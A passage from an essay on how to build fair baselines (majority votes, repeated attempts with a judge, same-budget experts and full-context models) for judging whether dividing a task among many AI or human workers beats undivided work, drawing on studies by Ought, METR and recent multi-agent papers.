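Adding voters doesn't always strengthen the baseline. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) cites earlier work in which accuracy rose and then fell as the number of voters grew, because the benchmark mixed easy and hard questions. Suppose workers are right 80% of the time on half the questions and 45% on the other half, with two possible answers to each. One worker averages 62.5%, a vote of five averages about 67%, and a vote of 101 averages about 58%. A tree that beats 101 voters might therefore lose to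 five. Researchers should compare the tree with the best vote of any size up to its budget, and choose that size on separate questions so that the baseline doesn't benefit from a size that scored well by chance.

### Nine studies with stronger baselines

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi extracted the results of 516 multi-agent configurations from nine published studies and compared them with the baselines each study reported. Five of the studies reported accuracy for both a single pass and a vote over several samples, which yields 318 paired comparisons. The multi-agent system beat the single pass in 123 of them, but in 53 of those 123 it failed to beat the vote. Only 15 of those 53 wins over the single pass exceeded what chance could explain.

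Eight studies had a baseline with repeated samples or a matched budget. Across their 474 comparisons, the multi-agent systems scored 0.042 lower than the baseline on average and scored higher in 26% of them. The average difference was negative in all eight studies, ranging from −0.007 to −0.073. The ninth study reported a gain of 0.020, but its costs were read off a graph rather than matched question by question.

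Under the directional rule, a baseline did at least as well as the system in 356 of the 516 configurations while using no more of a known resource. In 51, the system beat the baseline under an equal resource limit or while using fewer resources. The other 109 remain undetermined, mostly because the system beat only baselines that used fewer resources than it did.

These figures are a good reason to distrust any reported gain over a single pass. They don't estimate how often multi-agent systems fail in general, because Sajjadi Mohammadabadi chose the first five studies without a systematic search, six of the nine are sceptical audits, and one paper supplies 180 of the configurations.

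The 474 comparisons provide less evidence about decomposition, because half of them involve debates among equals, in which every agent sees the whole question. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) did test systems that divide the task. In one design, a planner split the question into ordered steps, which workers handled one after another, passing messages forward. In a second, the planner chose roughly independent subtasks for workers to solve in parallel. In a third, each worker answered the whole question and a judge picked one of the answers. All three designs had the same budget of thinking tokens as a single model. Averaged over 48 comparisons each, the ordered steps scored 0.015 below the single model, the parallel subtasks 0.027 below it and the independent workers 0.042 below it. The audit's main analysis includes only the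 ordered-steps design.

Both ways of dividing the question therefore did slightly better than repetition on the same budget, by 0.027 and 0.015. This is the most direct evidence on the matter in the audit, but it is weak, because the answer was chosen by a judge rather than a vote and the questions were too short for dividing them to help with a crowded context. It is unclear whether one long attempt is generally a harder baseline to beat than several short ones. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) found that, at equal numbers of generated tokens, votes did at least as well as debate, and debate beat one model that reasoned for longer, contrary to Tran and Kiela.

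A much larger gain comes from the SMFR benchmark, whose tasks involve a lot of context. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, note that GPT-5 scored 57.0% there with a vote and 96.5% with a decomposition that experts designed. Automated multi-agent frameworks scored between 20.2% and 63.0%, so the result depended heavily on who designed the decomposition. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi attributes the result partly to tools that the experts built for the task. The voters didn't have those tools, so the 39.5-point gain reflects both the tools and the decomposition.

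### Repeated attempts with a judge

Some tasks come with a reliable way to check an answer, and then independent workers don't need to vote. Dong and Shigida (2026), in *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning*, tested this at Princeton University with 216 problems from Codeforces, a site for programming contests. They compared three ways to spend up to $2 or 50 model calls per problem:

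- repeated attempts, each a single call that writes a complete program
- one agent with the full budget, which can run and debug its code in a terminal
- three separate agents with a third of the budget each

A problem counted as solved if the site's judge accepted any of the programs. At every budget, whether in dollars or in calls, repeated attempts solved more problems than either arrangement of agents. This held for each model and all three difficulty levels, even though the agents benefited from prompt caching.

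Dong and Shigida also derive a measure for choosing between methods. If an attempt succeeds with probability p and costs c, the best method to repeat on a large budget is the one with the highest −ln(1 − p)/c. Suppose a single call costs 1 cent and succeeds 30% of the time, while an agent costs 4 cents and succeeds 60% of the time. The measure is about 0.36 for the call and 0.23 for the agent. Four calls cost as much as one agent, and at least one of them succeeds 76% of the time.

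The judge makes this baseline far stronger than a vote. If five independent workers each have a 30% chance of being right, at least one of them is right 83% of the time, but a majority is right only 16% of the time. The agents could also submit to the judge, so the comparison was fair in that respect, but it would be unfair if an experiment gave the judge only to the tree.

The study doesn't test decomposition, because each agent worked on the whole problem. Dong and Shigida used only one agent framework, and they expect agents to remain valuable for work that requires navigating a large codebase. For tree experiments, the study's lesson applies to tasks with a checker, where the tree's success rate has to exceed the probability that at least one of the baseline's attempts succeeds.

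### Where voting breaks down

Voting requires answers that can match. Two workers who write good summaries of the same article will not write the same one, so Choi and colleagues could not apply a simple vote to summaries. Code has the same problem. In *DIANOIA* (2026), taking five samples and voting improved accuracy on a programming benchmark by only 2 percentage points. For open-ended tasks, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proposes a baseline in which one extra call reads all the independent answers and selects or combines them. Many of the tasks that interested Ought, such as advice on how to invest $100,000 for the social good, would need this baseline.

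The right answer also has to be the most common one, though it doesn't need a majority. If 30% of workers give the right answer and the rest split evenly among seven wrong ones, the right answer will win a large enough vote. The GPT-3 direct answers at depth 3 were right only 1.6% of the time, but a vote might still have improved on that if the wrong answers were scattered. On AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, DIANOIA reports 56.7% for a vote of five and 70.0% for a single model. The difference is only four problems, so it is weak evidence against voting.

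Voting helps less when workers make the same mistakes. Anchan and Sen work out a simple case in which each worker is wrong with probability ε and the errors have a correlation of ρ. The vote's error rate then never falls below ρε, however many workers vote. With ε = 20% and ρ = 0.5, that minimum is 10%. People with different backgrounds may share fewer mistakes than copies of one model, so voting could be a stronger baseline for a human tree than for a tree of identical models.

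### Votes among workers who see only a part

Decomposition experiments face their most serious difficulty when no single worker has enough information to answer. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested this by having five copies of a small model choose among four candidates. All five copies saw four criteria that favoured a wrong candidate. Each also saw two of six others that together favoured the right one.

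| Method | Accuracy | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| One worker with a partial view | 14.1% | 793 |
| Vote of 5 with partial views | 7.7% | 3,965 |
| Vote of 30 with partial views | 1.0% | 23,002 |
| Debate among 5 with partial views | 18.2% | 23,604 |
| The same debate with messages from other questions | 24.8% | 34,819 |
| One worker with all the criteria | 92.5% | 777 |

Every partial view pointed towards the same wrong candidate, so a vote of five did worse than one worker, and a vote of 30 did even worse. The debate beat a vote of nearly equal cost by 17 points, but the vote was too weak for this to show whether the workers had combined their information. Guessing would have scored 25%, and the debate did better when the researcher replaced the real messages with messages about other questions. Workers almost never changed their minds when all four colleagues named the wrong candidate,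 but they often did when the messages were irrelevant.

A tree faces the same problem when its material is too long for one node. In the 13-node example, each leaf reads a ninth of the document. If the answer depends on facts in two different slices, no voter has both, and the tree could beat any number of voters. This would show that useful information passes between the nodes, which the debate above didn't achieve, but it wouldn't show that the tree uses its budget well.

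If the answer lies in a single slice, an ordinary vote fails simply because one voter in nine knows the answer and the other eight guess. A fairer baseline would let workers abstain when their slice doesn't contain the answer and count only the remaining votes. If a tree beats that baseline, its advantage comes from more than finding the right passage. Researchers also need to know how well workers can guess from the question alone. Ought checked this in its film review experiment by including judges who saw none of the text.

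The vote is a much better control when the whole task fits into one node and only time is short, as with a difficult 200-word mathematics problem and a 15-minute limit. Every voter has the same information as the tree. If the tree beats the best vote possible on the same budget, dividing the problem made better use of the 15-minute periods than repeating it. However, each voter starts from nothing and stops after 15 minutes, so the result does not show what one worker could have done with the total time.

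## Comparison with an expert given the same budget

The same-budget expert is one skilled person who works on the undivided task for as long as the tree's budget, in money or time, allows. A vote baseline instead divides that budget among many short attempts. With human workers, the 13-node tree takes 4¼ person-hours, so the expert gets 4¼ hours with the whole document and never has to write a subquestion or interpret one written by someone else.

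### Choosing the expert

An expert may have both more time and more knowledge than each of the tree's workers. If a tree of ordinary programmers loses to a number theorist on a number theory problem, the cause could be dividing the task or the programmers' lack of knowledge. To isolate the effect of dividing the task, experimenters should give the long stretch of time to someone from the same pool as the workers. A specialist is the better comparison for a customer who only wants the answer and could hire one.

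The experimenters also have to decide which of the expert's hours to count. Time spent reading the task's own material should count, because it counts towards the budget of the tree's workers too. It is harder to decide whether to count background learning. METR interviewed two frequent contributors to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public project to train a small language model to a fixed standard in as little time as possible. One of them spent about 70 hours on his first record, mostly on learning the code and the submission process, and about 10 minutes on his last. He also spent roughly 500 hours over a year thinking and chatting about ideas, or about 28 hours for each of his 18 records. An estimate that leaves out those hours greatly understates the time he spent. The experimenters should apply the same rule to the expert and the tree. If they leave out the hours that workers spent learning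 to divide questions, they can leave out the expert's education as well.

The experimenters must also say whether they match hours or pay, and whether the expert may use AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Each participant had eight hours of active time to speed up a script for fine-tuning a model. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the Opus 4.6 group got in eight. Two equally skilled experts given the same hours can therefore differ by a factor of almost two in how long they take to reach the same result, because of the model they use.

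METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025) describes a trial in which experienced developers, working on their own open-source projects, took 19% longer when they could use the AI tools of early 2025, though they believed the tools were making them faster. Those tools are long out of date, but the trial is a reason to measure the effect of AI help rather than assume it saves time. The fairest rule is probably to give the expert the same tools as the tree's workers and count the cost of those tools in both budgets.

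### The price of dividing the work

Unlike workers bound by the tree's rules, the expert can read the whole task, remember what she tried an hour ago and change her plan without explaining it to anyone. She would probably usually win on an equal budget, at least on tasks that one person can do.

An expert can beat a tree on the same budget even if division works. Suppose the expert solves 80% of a set of problems in four hours each, while the tree solves 50%. If the tree also reaches 80% when it gets 40 hours per problem, division works on these problems but needs ten times the budget. An experiment that stopped at four hours would have found only the 50%. The factored cognition hypothesis sets no limit on budget, so a loss at four hours is compatible with it. The comparison measures how efficient division is, which matters to someone deciding how to spend money. A win for the tree would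 be more informative, because it would show that division both works on these tasks and is worth paying for.

Comparing the two methods at equal budgets shows very little on easy tasks. Someone who can answer a question in ten minutes gains little from another two hours, and if the tree also gets the answer, the two methods tie. For these tasks, it is better to hold quality fixed and compare how much each method spent to reach it, which gives the overhead factor. Ought's experiments with people are mostly of this kind, although Ought did not design them to measure the overhead factor and never tested people working alone under controlled conditions.

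### Programming in ten-minute turns

From September to November 2018, Ought had volunteer programmers solve problems from Project Euler in relay. Project Euler is a website of mathematical puzzles that usually require a computer program, and it checks answers automatically. One of the simpler puzzles is to count the ways to write one hundred as a sum of at least two positive integers. The first player received the problem, a shared document for notes and a code editor. After ten minutes that player left, and someone who had seen none of the earlier work took over the notes and the code. The relay ended when a player computed the right answer.

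The players worked in a chain rather than a tree. Each could read the whole problem and everything earlier players had written, so Ought withheld no context by rule. In practice the time limit restricted context in a similar way, because a player could easily spend ten minutes just reading.

The players made 281 attempts at 40 problems and solved four of them in about 47 hours. Ought gave slightly different figures in 2018 and 2020, but the differences don't affect the result. In 2018 it reported 98 sign-ups, about 47 hours of work and 25 problems with at least five attempts. In 2020 it reported 103 players, 48 hours and 25 problems with chains of more than five people.

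Results varied a lot between problems. On Prize Strings, the players built quickly on each other's work and had the answer after three attempts, or half an hour at most. On another problem, 13 attempts produced an answer that was wrong by about a hundred-millionth, which still counted as unsolved. The longest chain, on Pandigital Step Numbers, had 41 players who worked for nearly seven hours in total. They made substantial progress, but one line of the code set a value incorrectly and nobody fixed it, which is probably why the chain failed. Someone working alone for seven hours would have had time to check the program line by line, while each of the 41 players had ten minutes to understand a large program and find the bug.

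One player recalled opening a ten-page document that recorded everything people had tried but gave no clear next step. On some problems, reading took up the player's whole turn. Turns went best when an earlier player had left a task that made sense by itself. For example, on a problem about prime numbers, somebody had noted that the group needed a fast test for whether a number is prime, which a programmer can write in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the problem.

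Ought estimated that one of its players would need 20 to 90 minutes to solve such a problem alone. The 47 hours would have allowed 31 to 141 solo attempts. Even 31 attempts would have been enough to try more than three quarters of the 40 problems once. The relay used nearly 12 hours for each problem it solved, or 8 to 35 times the estimated solo time.

These ratios can't be treated as overhead factors, partly because nobody ran the solo attempts. Ought found that skill at these problems varied widely and that some participants could not have solved them alone either, so 141 attempts would not have produced 141 solutions. This also makes it hard to blame the relay's failures on the format.

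Many of the relays also stopped before a competent programmer working alone could have expected to finish. The 281 attempts averaged seven per problem, or 70 minutes, and 15 of the problems had at most four attempts, or 40 minutes. The time spent on an unsolved problem is only a lower limit on the time the relay would have needed, and for many problems that limit is very low.

Players' inexperience, by contrast, makes the relay look worse than it might become. Players typically needed several attempts to understand that the group did well when each person made a small contribution and left the problem in better shape for the next. Restating the problem in simpler terms, writing tests for subproblems and keeping a list of good next steps seemed to help. Players also had little reason to trust code from strangers, who sometimes introduced bugs, so Ought switched to fixed teams.

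Ought concluded only that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient than the usual way of solving such problems. That seems about right, since the experiment supports a guess about which approach is more efficient but can't show by how much.

### Reading comprehension in a tree

Ought's reading comprehension sessions from the same period are more relevant because participants worked in trees and saw only their own node. The estimate given earlier was at least 1 to 2 hours per question in a tree, compared with 5 to 10 minutes alone. If the questions that were quickest to answer alone were also quickest in a tree, the overhead factor is about 12. Without that assumption, it could be anywhere from 6 (one hour against ten minutes) to 24 (two hours against five minutes).

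If the 1 to 2 hours are clock time rather than person-hours, the factor also depends on how many of the 7 to 10 participants worked on each question. In the second session, the participants divided their time among five questions.

| Meaning of "1 to 2 hours" | Person-hours per question | Overhead factor |
|---|---|---|
| Person-hours | 1 to 2 | 6 to 24 |
| Clock hours, with 7 to 10 people spread over five questions | 1.4 to 4 | 8 to 48 |
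| Clock hours, with 7 to 10 people on one question | 7 to 20 | 42 to 240 |

Ought said that participants solved only a few of the questions they attempted because sessions were limited to one hour. That suggests the hours are clock hours, but the first row fits as well, since five questions at 1 to 2 person-hours each would use up most or all of a session with 7 to 10 people. The last row is the least likely, because participants in the one session that Ought describes in detail did not all work on a single question. The sessions support nothing more precise than a factor between 6 and 48, and the true value may be higher, since Ought wrote "at least".

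At the usual 90 seconds per node, one to two person-hours would allow 40 to 80 turns, whereas a single reader answers the same question in the time of four to seven. Much of the extra time presumably went to reading instructions, phrasing subquestions and interpreting the answers.

Ought was confident that its participants could learn to solve the questions reliably with more practice and more time per question, which would make the trees workable despite the overhead. Ought also thought that these questions probably hadn't reached the hardest part of factored cognition. The overhead factor could therefore be much larger or smaller on the tasks people would want a tree for, and the sessions don't show which.

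### What crowdsourcing studies add

Crowdsourcing researchers had divided work among people for years before Ought did, usually to get more out of cheap online workers. Their experiments are larger and better controlled than Ought's, but use simpler tasks.

*Break It Down* (Cheng, Teevan and colleagues, 2015) provides the cleanest measurement of overhead. Its 110 participants added up a receipt, sorted seven lines of text or transcribed about 30 seconds of audio. Each participant did the same type of task both whole and in small steps, so differences in skill between people cannot explain the result. In the divided version of the receipt task, the participant saw one item at a time and added its price to a running total.

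Dividing the work made it slower and more accurate. Adding up a whole receipt without interruptions took about 55 seconds. Cheng and colleagues write that dividing the task added about 42 seconds, but the coefficients of their statistical model imply about 19. The overhead factor was therefore about 1.8 or 1.3, far below any estimate for Ought's trees. In the same model, the share of receipts with a wrong total fell from about 10% to 5%. Sorting also took significantly longer when divided, but transcription did not, perhaps because people who transcribed the whole clip already paused it as they went.

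The gain in accuracy has not yet been shown at an equal time budget. Participants who added up the whole receipt stopped when they had a total. If they had spent another 42 seconds checking it, they could have gone through about three quarters of the items again and might have caught some of the same errors. A same-budget baseline would have tested this.

One would also expect low overhead from this design. The researchers had worked out the division in advance, and one person did all the steps, so nobody had to explain anything to anyone else. Ought's participants had to invent each division and explain it to a stranger. If the two sets of numbers are comparable at all, the contrast suggests that a tree's overhead comes mostly from planning and communication, and much less from the small size of the pieces.

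CrowdForge, a system developed at Carnegie Mellon University, came closer to a real tree and also had a baseline with nearly the same cost. Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, wrote encyclopedia-style articles about New York City. One worker outlined the article, others each added one fact under a heading, and others turned the facts under each heading into a paragraph. An article took 36 jobs on average and cost $3.26. For comparison, eight workers were each paid $3.05 to write a whole article alone.

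The groups' five articles received an average rating of 4.01 out of 5, against 3.75 for the individuals' eight. Carnegie Mellon University reported that the quality of the groups' articles also varied less. This is a rare case of divided work beating undivided work for about the same money. But the difference is small, and with only 13 articles it barely reached the usual threshold for statistical significance. The experiment also matched pay but not time. The individuals wrote 393 words on average and the groups 658, so a lone writer may have stopped once the article seemed worth three dollars. And the individuals came from the same marketplace as the groups, so the result doesn't show how a professional writer would have done. Aniket Kittur, who led the work, said it was significant because it showed that crowds can do creative work, not because it made articles cheaper.

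A later system from the same university, the Knowledge Accelerator, produced much better articles but cost much more. *Big Thinking in Small Pieces* (Spice, 2016) describes how Mechanical Turk workers each researched a small part of a question, such as how to unclog a bathroom drain, and a machine learning program organised what they found. No person had an overview of the whole task. Except on travel, paid reviewers rated the articles on 11 questions significantly higher than comparison web pages, which included the top five Google results and some pages by well-known experts.

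The articles cost about $100 each. The cost of the web pages is unclear, and they were written for general readers, not in response to these 11 questions. A same-budget comparison would have given an expert $100 worth of time to answer the same question for the same reviewers. At the $52 an hour used earlier, that is just under two hours, which seems like plenty of time to write an article about a blocked drain. The study is good evidence that workers who each see a small part can produce a strong report, but without that comparison it doesn't show whether this is a sensible way to buy one. Kittur thought the cost might fall substantially if the results could be a list instead of a coherent article, which again suggests that much of the money goes on fitting the pieces together.

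### Budgets at which the lead changes

All of these comparisons use a single budget or a single level of quality. The winner can change with the budget, and the clearest examples come from comparisons of people with AI agents. Each agent works on the whole problem with all its material, rather than as a tree that divides it, so the scores provide no evidence about decomposition. But the same method of comparison can be applied to trees.

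On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that METR published in 2024, agents did better than human experts on small time budgets and worse on large ones. METR notes the same pattern in PaperBench, a 2025 test in which agents try to reproduce AI research papers. An experiment with only one time budget could therefore have found agents better or worse than experts, depending on the budget chosen.

METR explains the pattern with a model based on picking apples. An agent may make more progress than a person with the first $1,000 but gain less from a second $1,000. If it can find only certain kinds of improvement, it uses up the easy ones and then stalls, like a picker who can reach only the lower branches. People progress more slowly but keep going for longer. A decomposition tree could stall in the same way if its workers find only the ideas that fit into 15 minutes. More nodes would then produce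 more of the same ideas, and an expert with enough time would overtake the tree.

The expenditure horizon is the spending level at which the two curves cross. To find it for the NanoGPT speedrun, METR first estimated what progress costs when people do the work. Based on its interviews and an AI model's estimates of the effort behind each past contribution, it estimated that each 1% reduction in training time took about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. METR then had six AI models work on the March 2026 version of the code, with up to $10,000 each for model calls and computing time.

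Claude Opus 4.8 made the training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1%. Their expenditure horizons were $3,300 and $2,300, so beyond a few thousand dollars, human work achieved more for the same money. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but it disappeared when METR reran the models' solutions, and their horizons were zero.

These horizons depend heavily on the estimate for human work, as METR shows by varying it.

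| Assumed human cost of a 1% improvement | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

A tenfold change in the assumed cost of human work changes the horizon of Opus 4.8 by a factor of 120, and the ranking of the two models reverses at the lowest assumed cost. The largest horizon exceeds the $10,000 that METR allowed for a run. The human and agent budgets also cover different expenses. Computing time made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most agent runs, but METR left the contributors' own computing costs out of the human estimate because they were modest. The measured speed-up also doesn't fully capture quality, since the project's maintainer would have accepted changes worth about 60% of the gain from Opus 4.8 and 50% of the gain from GPT-5.5.

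The RE-Bench result dates from 2024, and the NanoGPT figures are also becoming outdated. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, provided that progress was easy to verify, but were significantly weaker on tasks that required strategic judgement. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models were rapidly gaining the abilities that matter for AI research, and that these abilities were becoming harder to measure. If agents come to lead at every budget, the curves will no longer cross and the expenditure horizon will be undefined. METR expected this to happen at some point and suggested that researchers then measure the returns to spending on agents directly, for example in dollars per 1% of improvement.

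To apply the method to decomposition, researchers would run the tree and the expert at several budgets and plot the quality of both against cost. The curves might well cross in the opposite direction from METR's. The expert probably leads on small budgets, because part of the tree's budget goes to dividing the task and combining the answers. The tree can overtake her only if she tires or runs out of ideas while extra nodes still help. METR's definition assumes that returns to spending on agents shrink faster than returns to spending on people. Nobody knows which shrink faster when the agents are arranged in a tree, so researchers should publish both curves and not just the point where they meet.

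The expert's curve is easier to collect. If the experimenters save her best answer every 15 minutes, one four-hour session provides 16 points. A tree that stops early may have no answer at the top, so each point on its curve needs a separate run planned for that budget from the start.

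## Comparison with a model that sees the whole task

A full-context model receives the whole task and all its material in a single context. It resembles the same-budget expert, except that experimenters can use the same model that works at the tree's nodes, so neither side has more skill. In the 13-node example, the full-context model reads the 6,000-token document in one call, which costs about 5 cents at Fable 5.2 prices. That leaves 30 cents of the tree's 35-cent budget, enough to write about 7,400 tokens. The tree writes only 5,100 tokens, of which 2,400 are subquestions and combined answers.

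A single model that sees the whole task is usually the hardest baseline for a tree to beat. A vote baseline also shows every worker the whole task, but each attempt starts from scratch. The full-context model builds on its own earlier reasoning, uses none of its budget on messages, and loses no information through them. A leaf in a tree has to select which details of its slice to pass on without seeing the other slices. If it omits a detail that the task needs, the nodes above it never receive it.

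### Why messages cannot add information

Tran and Kiela turned this intuition into a mathematical argument in April 2026. In their argument, Y is the correct answer, C is everything the single model can see, including its own earlier reasoning, and M is the messages that agents pass to each other.

1. The agents write M from C, so M is connected to Y only through C.
2. The data processing inequality, a standard theorem of information theory, then gives I(Y;C) ≥ I(Y;M). Here I(Y;C) is the mutual information between Y and C, or how much knowing C reduces uncertainty about Y.
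3. It follows that H(Y|M) ≥ H(Y|C), where H is the uncertainty that remains. Someone who has only the messages is at least as unsure of the answer as someone who has the full context.
4. Let P(X) be the lowest error rate that any rule for answering could achieve when it sees only X. Someone who holds C can write the same messages and then apply the best rule for reading them. This gives the same error rate as the team, so P(C) ≤ P(M).

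Suppose a document records two coin tosses and the question is whether they matched. Someone who reads the document is always right, while someone who sees only a message naming the first toss is right half the time. A better message could close this gap, but no message could make its reader more accurate than someone who reads the document.

### What the argument assumes

The first assumption is that the messages depend only on C, apart from random variation, which adds no information about the answer. But if a worker searches the web, runs a program or asks a customer a question, its message can contain evidence that C lacked. Experimenters can make the comparison somewhat fairer by giving the single model the same tools. The result then depends on which system finds more useful evidence for the money it spends, which can't be determined from the theorem.

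The argument also assumes that the model uses its context perfectly. P(C) is the error rate of the best possible rule, but a real model may do worse, for example by overlooking a clause in the middle of a long contract. Tran and Kiela allow for this by writing C̃ for the part of the context that the model can still use effectively. The theorem guarantees that C is at least as informative as M, but it doesn't guarantee this for C̃, so a tree can make fewer errors than a single model that uses its context badly enough. If the input doesn't fit into the model's context window, the theorem compares the tree with a single model that can't be run on the whole input.

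The third difficulty is that the proof accounts for information but not for computation. The question "What is 351 × 5019?" determines its answer, so H(Y|C) is zero before anyone has done any arithmetic. A message that 300 × 5019 is 1,505,700 adds no information in this sense, but it helps someone who can't multiply large numbers in their head. The best possible rule has unlimited time to compute, and the token budget doesn't appear in the proof.

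A more practical version of the argument accounts for the budget. In principle, a full-context model could write out the work of every node in turn, within one context, using about as many output tokens as the tree. This would take longer than running the nodes in parallel, and the model would have to keep track of its place as the text grew. Only an experiment can show whether real models do this well.

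### Equal thinking budgets on short questions

Tran and Kiela tested the idea on FRAMES and MuSiQue, two sets of questions that require combining several facts. They used Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro. The single model and the multi-agent teams had the same budget of thinking tokens. The budget excluded prompts, so the messages that agents read from each other did not count toward it.

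The table gives accuracy averaged over the four models and two sets of questions.

| Thinking tokens allowed | Single model | Ordered steps | Parallel subtasks | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.290 | 0.364 | 0.322 | 0.370 |
| 500 | 0.390 | 0.376 | 0.342 | 0.380 |
| 1,000 | 0.418 | 0.379 | 0.369 | 0.388 |
| 2,000 | 0.421 | 0.389 | 0.383 | 0.403 |
| 5,000 | 0.427 | 0.386 | 0.396 | 0.420 |
| 10,000 | 0.426 | 0.387 | 0.399 | 0.420 |

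The parallel design, in which separate workers solve roughly independent subtasks, is the closest to a tree. It beat the single model by 0.032 at 100 tokens and lost by 0.048 at 500. The single model had the highest average at every budget from 500 tokens up.

The parallel design's win at 100 tokens is weak evidence about decomposition, because the two systems did not use the same budget in practice. Most of the lead came from Gemini 2.5 Pro on FRAMES, where the parallel design scored 0.530 and the single model 0.368. According to Google's token counts, the parallel design used 219 thinking tokens per question there and the single model 84. On the Qwen and DeepSeek models, where both systems stayed within the 100-token limit, the parallel design scored 0.007 lower on average than the single model. Tran and Kiela also note that no system reasons usefully in 100 tokens.

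Actual token use also differed from the requested budget at the high end of the scale, because the limits were maximums that systems did not have to reach. With 10,000 tokens allowed, Qwen used an average of 1,307 on FRAMES when it worked alone and 3,001 in the parallel design. The parallel design had narrowed the gap to the single model by this budget, but with Qwen it used more than twice as many tokens.

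Gemini posed a further problem because Google treats the requested thinking budget as a guide rather than a strict limit. With 10,000 tokens requested on MuSiQue, the reported usage for Gemini 2.5 Flash was 1,687 tokens, but the displayed reasoning was only about 359 tokens long, barely more than the 354 displayed with a budget of 1,000. Tran and Kiela suggest that the reported count may include reasoning that is never displayed. Because they could not match the systems' actual token use, they matched the requested budgets.

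These discrepancies mostly favour the teams, which makes the single model's lead more convincing and the teams' occasional wins less so. Debate on Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.470 on MuSiQue with 5,000 tokens requested, against 0.419 for the single model, but its reported token use was three times as high. The single model could also do better with a different prompt. When Tran and Kiela asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to consider several interpretations before answering, its MuSiQue score at 10,000 tokens rose from 0.338 to 0.369.

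Even the parallel design is not a full tree, because each worker's prompt contains the original question as well as its subtask. On questions this short, a tree whose workers received only their subtasks would probably do worse, since it would need the same planning and combining but give its workers less information.

### How answers get lost

Tran and Kiela compared the mistakes of the single model with those of the ordered-steps design on MuSiQue. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1,000 tokens, only the ordered-steps design was right on 72 questions, and only the single model was right on 124. Both were right on 265, and both were wrong on 714. The ordered-steps design considered about twice as many people, places and other entities per question. This sometimes led it to an answer that the single model missed, but at other times it drifted from the question.

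Some of the team's losses are what the argument about messages predicts. In 23 of the 124 questions that only the single model got right, the correct answer appeared somewhere in the team's reasoning but not in its final answer. The single model made the same mistake in 9 of the 72 questions that only the team got right. But this mistake explains less than a fifth of the team's losses, and more often the team never wrote down the correct answer.

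To test whether teams gain when a model uses its context badly, the researchers damaged Qwen3-30B's reasoning before it answered. When they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, the single model still led by 0.243 to 0.217. At 70%, the ordered steps led by 0.225 to 0.200. Masking tokens produced a smaller reversal, while deleting tokens or inserting irrelevant sentences left the single model ahead at the heaviest level. These results support the prediction only indirectly, because the damage affected the model's own reasoning and not the material it had to read. The experiment therefore tests robustness to damaged reasoning more than the ability to read a long document. It also left out the parallel design.

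The models are now old, and newer ones could be better at working in teams. Tran and Kiela tested this by running five Gemini models on MuSiQue without a limit on thinking. From the weakest Gemini model to the strongest, accuracy rose from 0.258 to 0.491 for the single model and from 0.255 to 0.489 for the ordered steps. These results suggest that on short questions a better model improves both systems about equally.

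### Gains and losses on longer tasks

A team of agents has more opportunity to help on tasks that require many actions, such as web research. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested 260 combinations of model, benchmark and design on six benchmarks of this kind. Four of the designs were teams. In the centralized design, which is the closest to a tree, a coordinator gives subtasks to other agents and combines their findings. Under the paper's formal definition, every agent starts with the description of the whole task, so these teams also divide the work without hiding the whole task from any agent.

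The changes in this table are relative to the single agent's score.

| Benchmark | Single agent's score | Change with centralized team | Range over all four team designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial research) | 0.349 | +80.8% | +57% to +81% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 0.318 | +0.2% | −35% to +9% |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 0.629 | −1.2% | −11% to +6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 0.522 | −3.1% | −15% to −2% |
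| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 0.344 | −19.2% | −19% to +2% |
| PlanCraft (crafting items in Minecraft) | 0.568 | −50.3% | −70% to −39% |

On the financial tasks, one agent could study news and regulation while another read company filings and a third assessed the effect on operations. A single agent worked through the same sources one after another and covered less of the material. The data processing argument doesn't apply here, because the agents were collecting evidence that nobody had at the start. In PlanCraft, by contrast, a single agent could look up a recipe, move the materials and craft the item in three turns. The team used up its budget on unnecessary work by assigning one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that everyone could already see.

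The gain on the financial task is large, 28 percentage points, but it may not have come at equal cost. Kim and colleagues report that they matched total reasoning tokens, at an average of 4,800 per trial, but the centralized teams averaged 27.7 turns and the single agents 7.2. Across all six benchmarks, the two had almost the same success rate, but the teams' success per token was less than a third as high, which implies that they used about three times as many tokens of some kind. The result is good evidence that a team can do much better on a task that divides naturally, but weaker evidence that a single agent with the same budget could not have done as well.

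### The 45% rule

Kim and colleagues also derived a rule that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of the tasks. The rule comes from an equation that predicts a system's success from nine measured quantities, such as the number of agents and tools, and from combinations of them. In that equation, the effect of adding agents is roughly 0.040 − 0.236s, where s is the single agent's score in standard deviations above the average. The effect reaches zero at s = 0.17, or a score of about 45%.

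That threshold is doubtful. The 95% interval for the estimate of 0.040 runs from −0.074 to 0.155, which alone is enough to move the threshold from about 0.3 standard deviations below the average to about 0.7 above it. The estimate of −0.236 is also doubtful, because it loses statistical significance when the analysis accounts for similarity between results from the same benchmark. The link between the single agent's score and the success of the whole system still holds, but this is a weaker finding, since a model that does well alone will tend to do well in a team too, whether or not the team adds anything.

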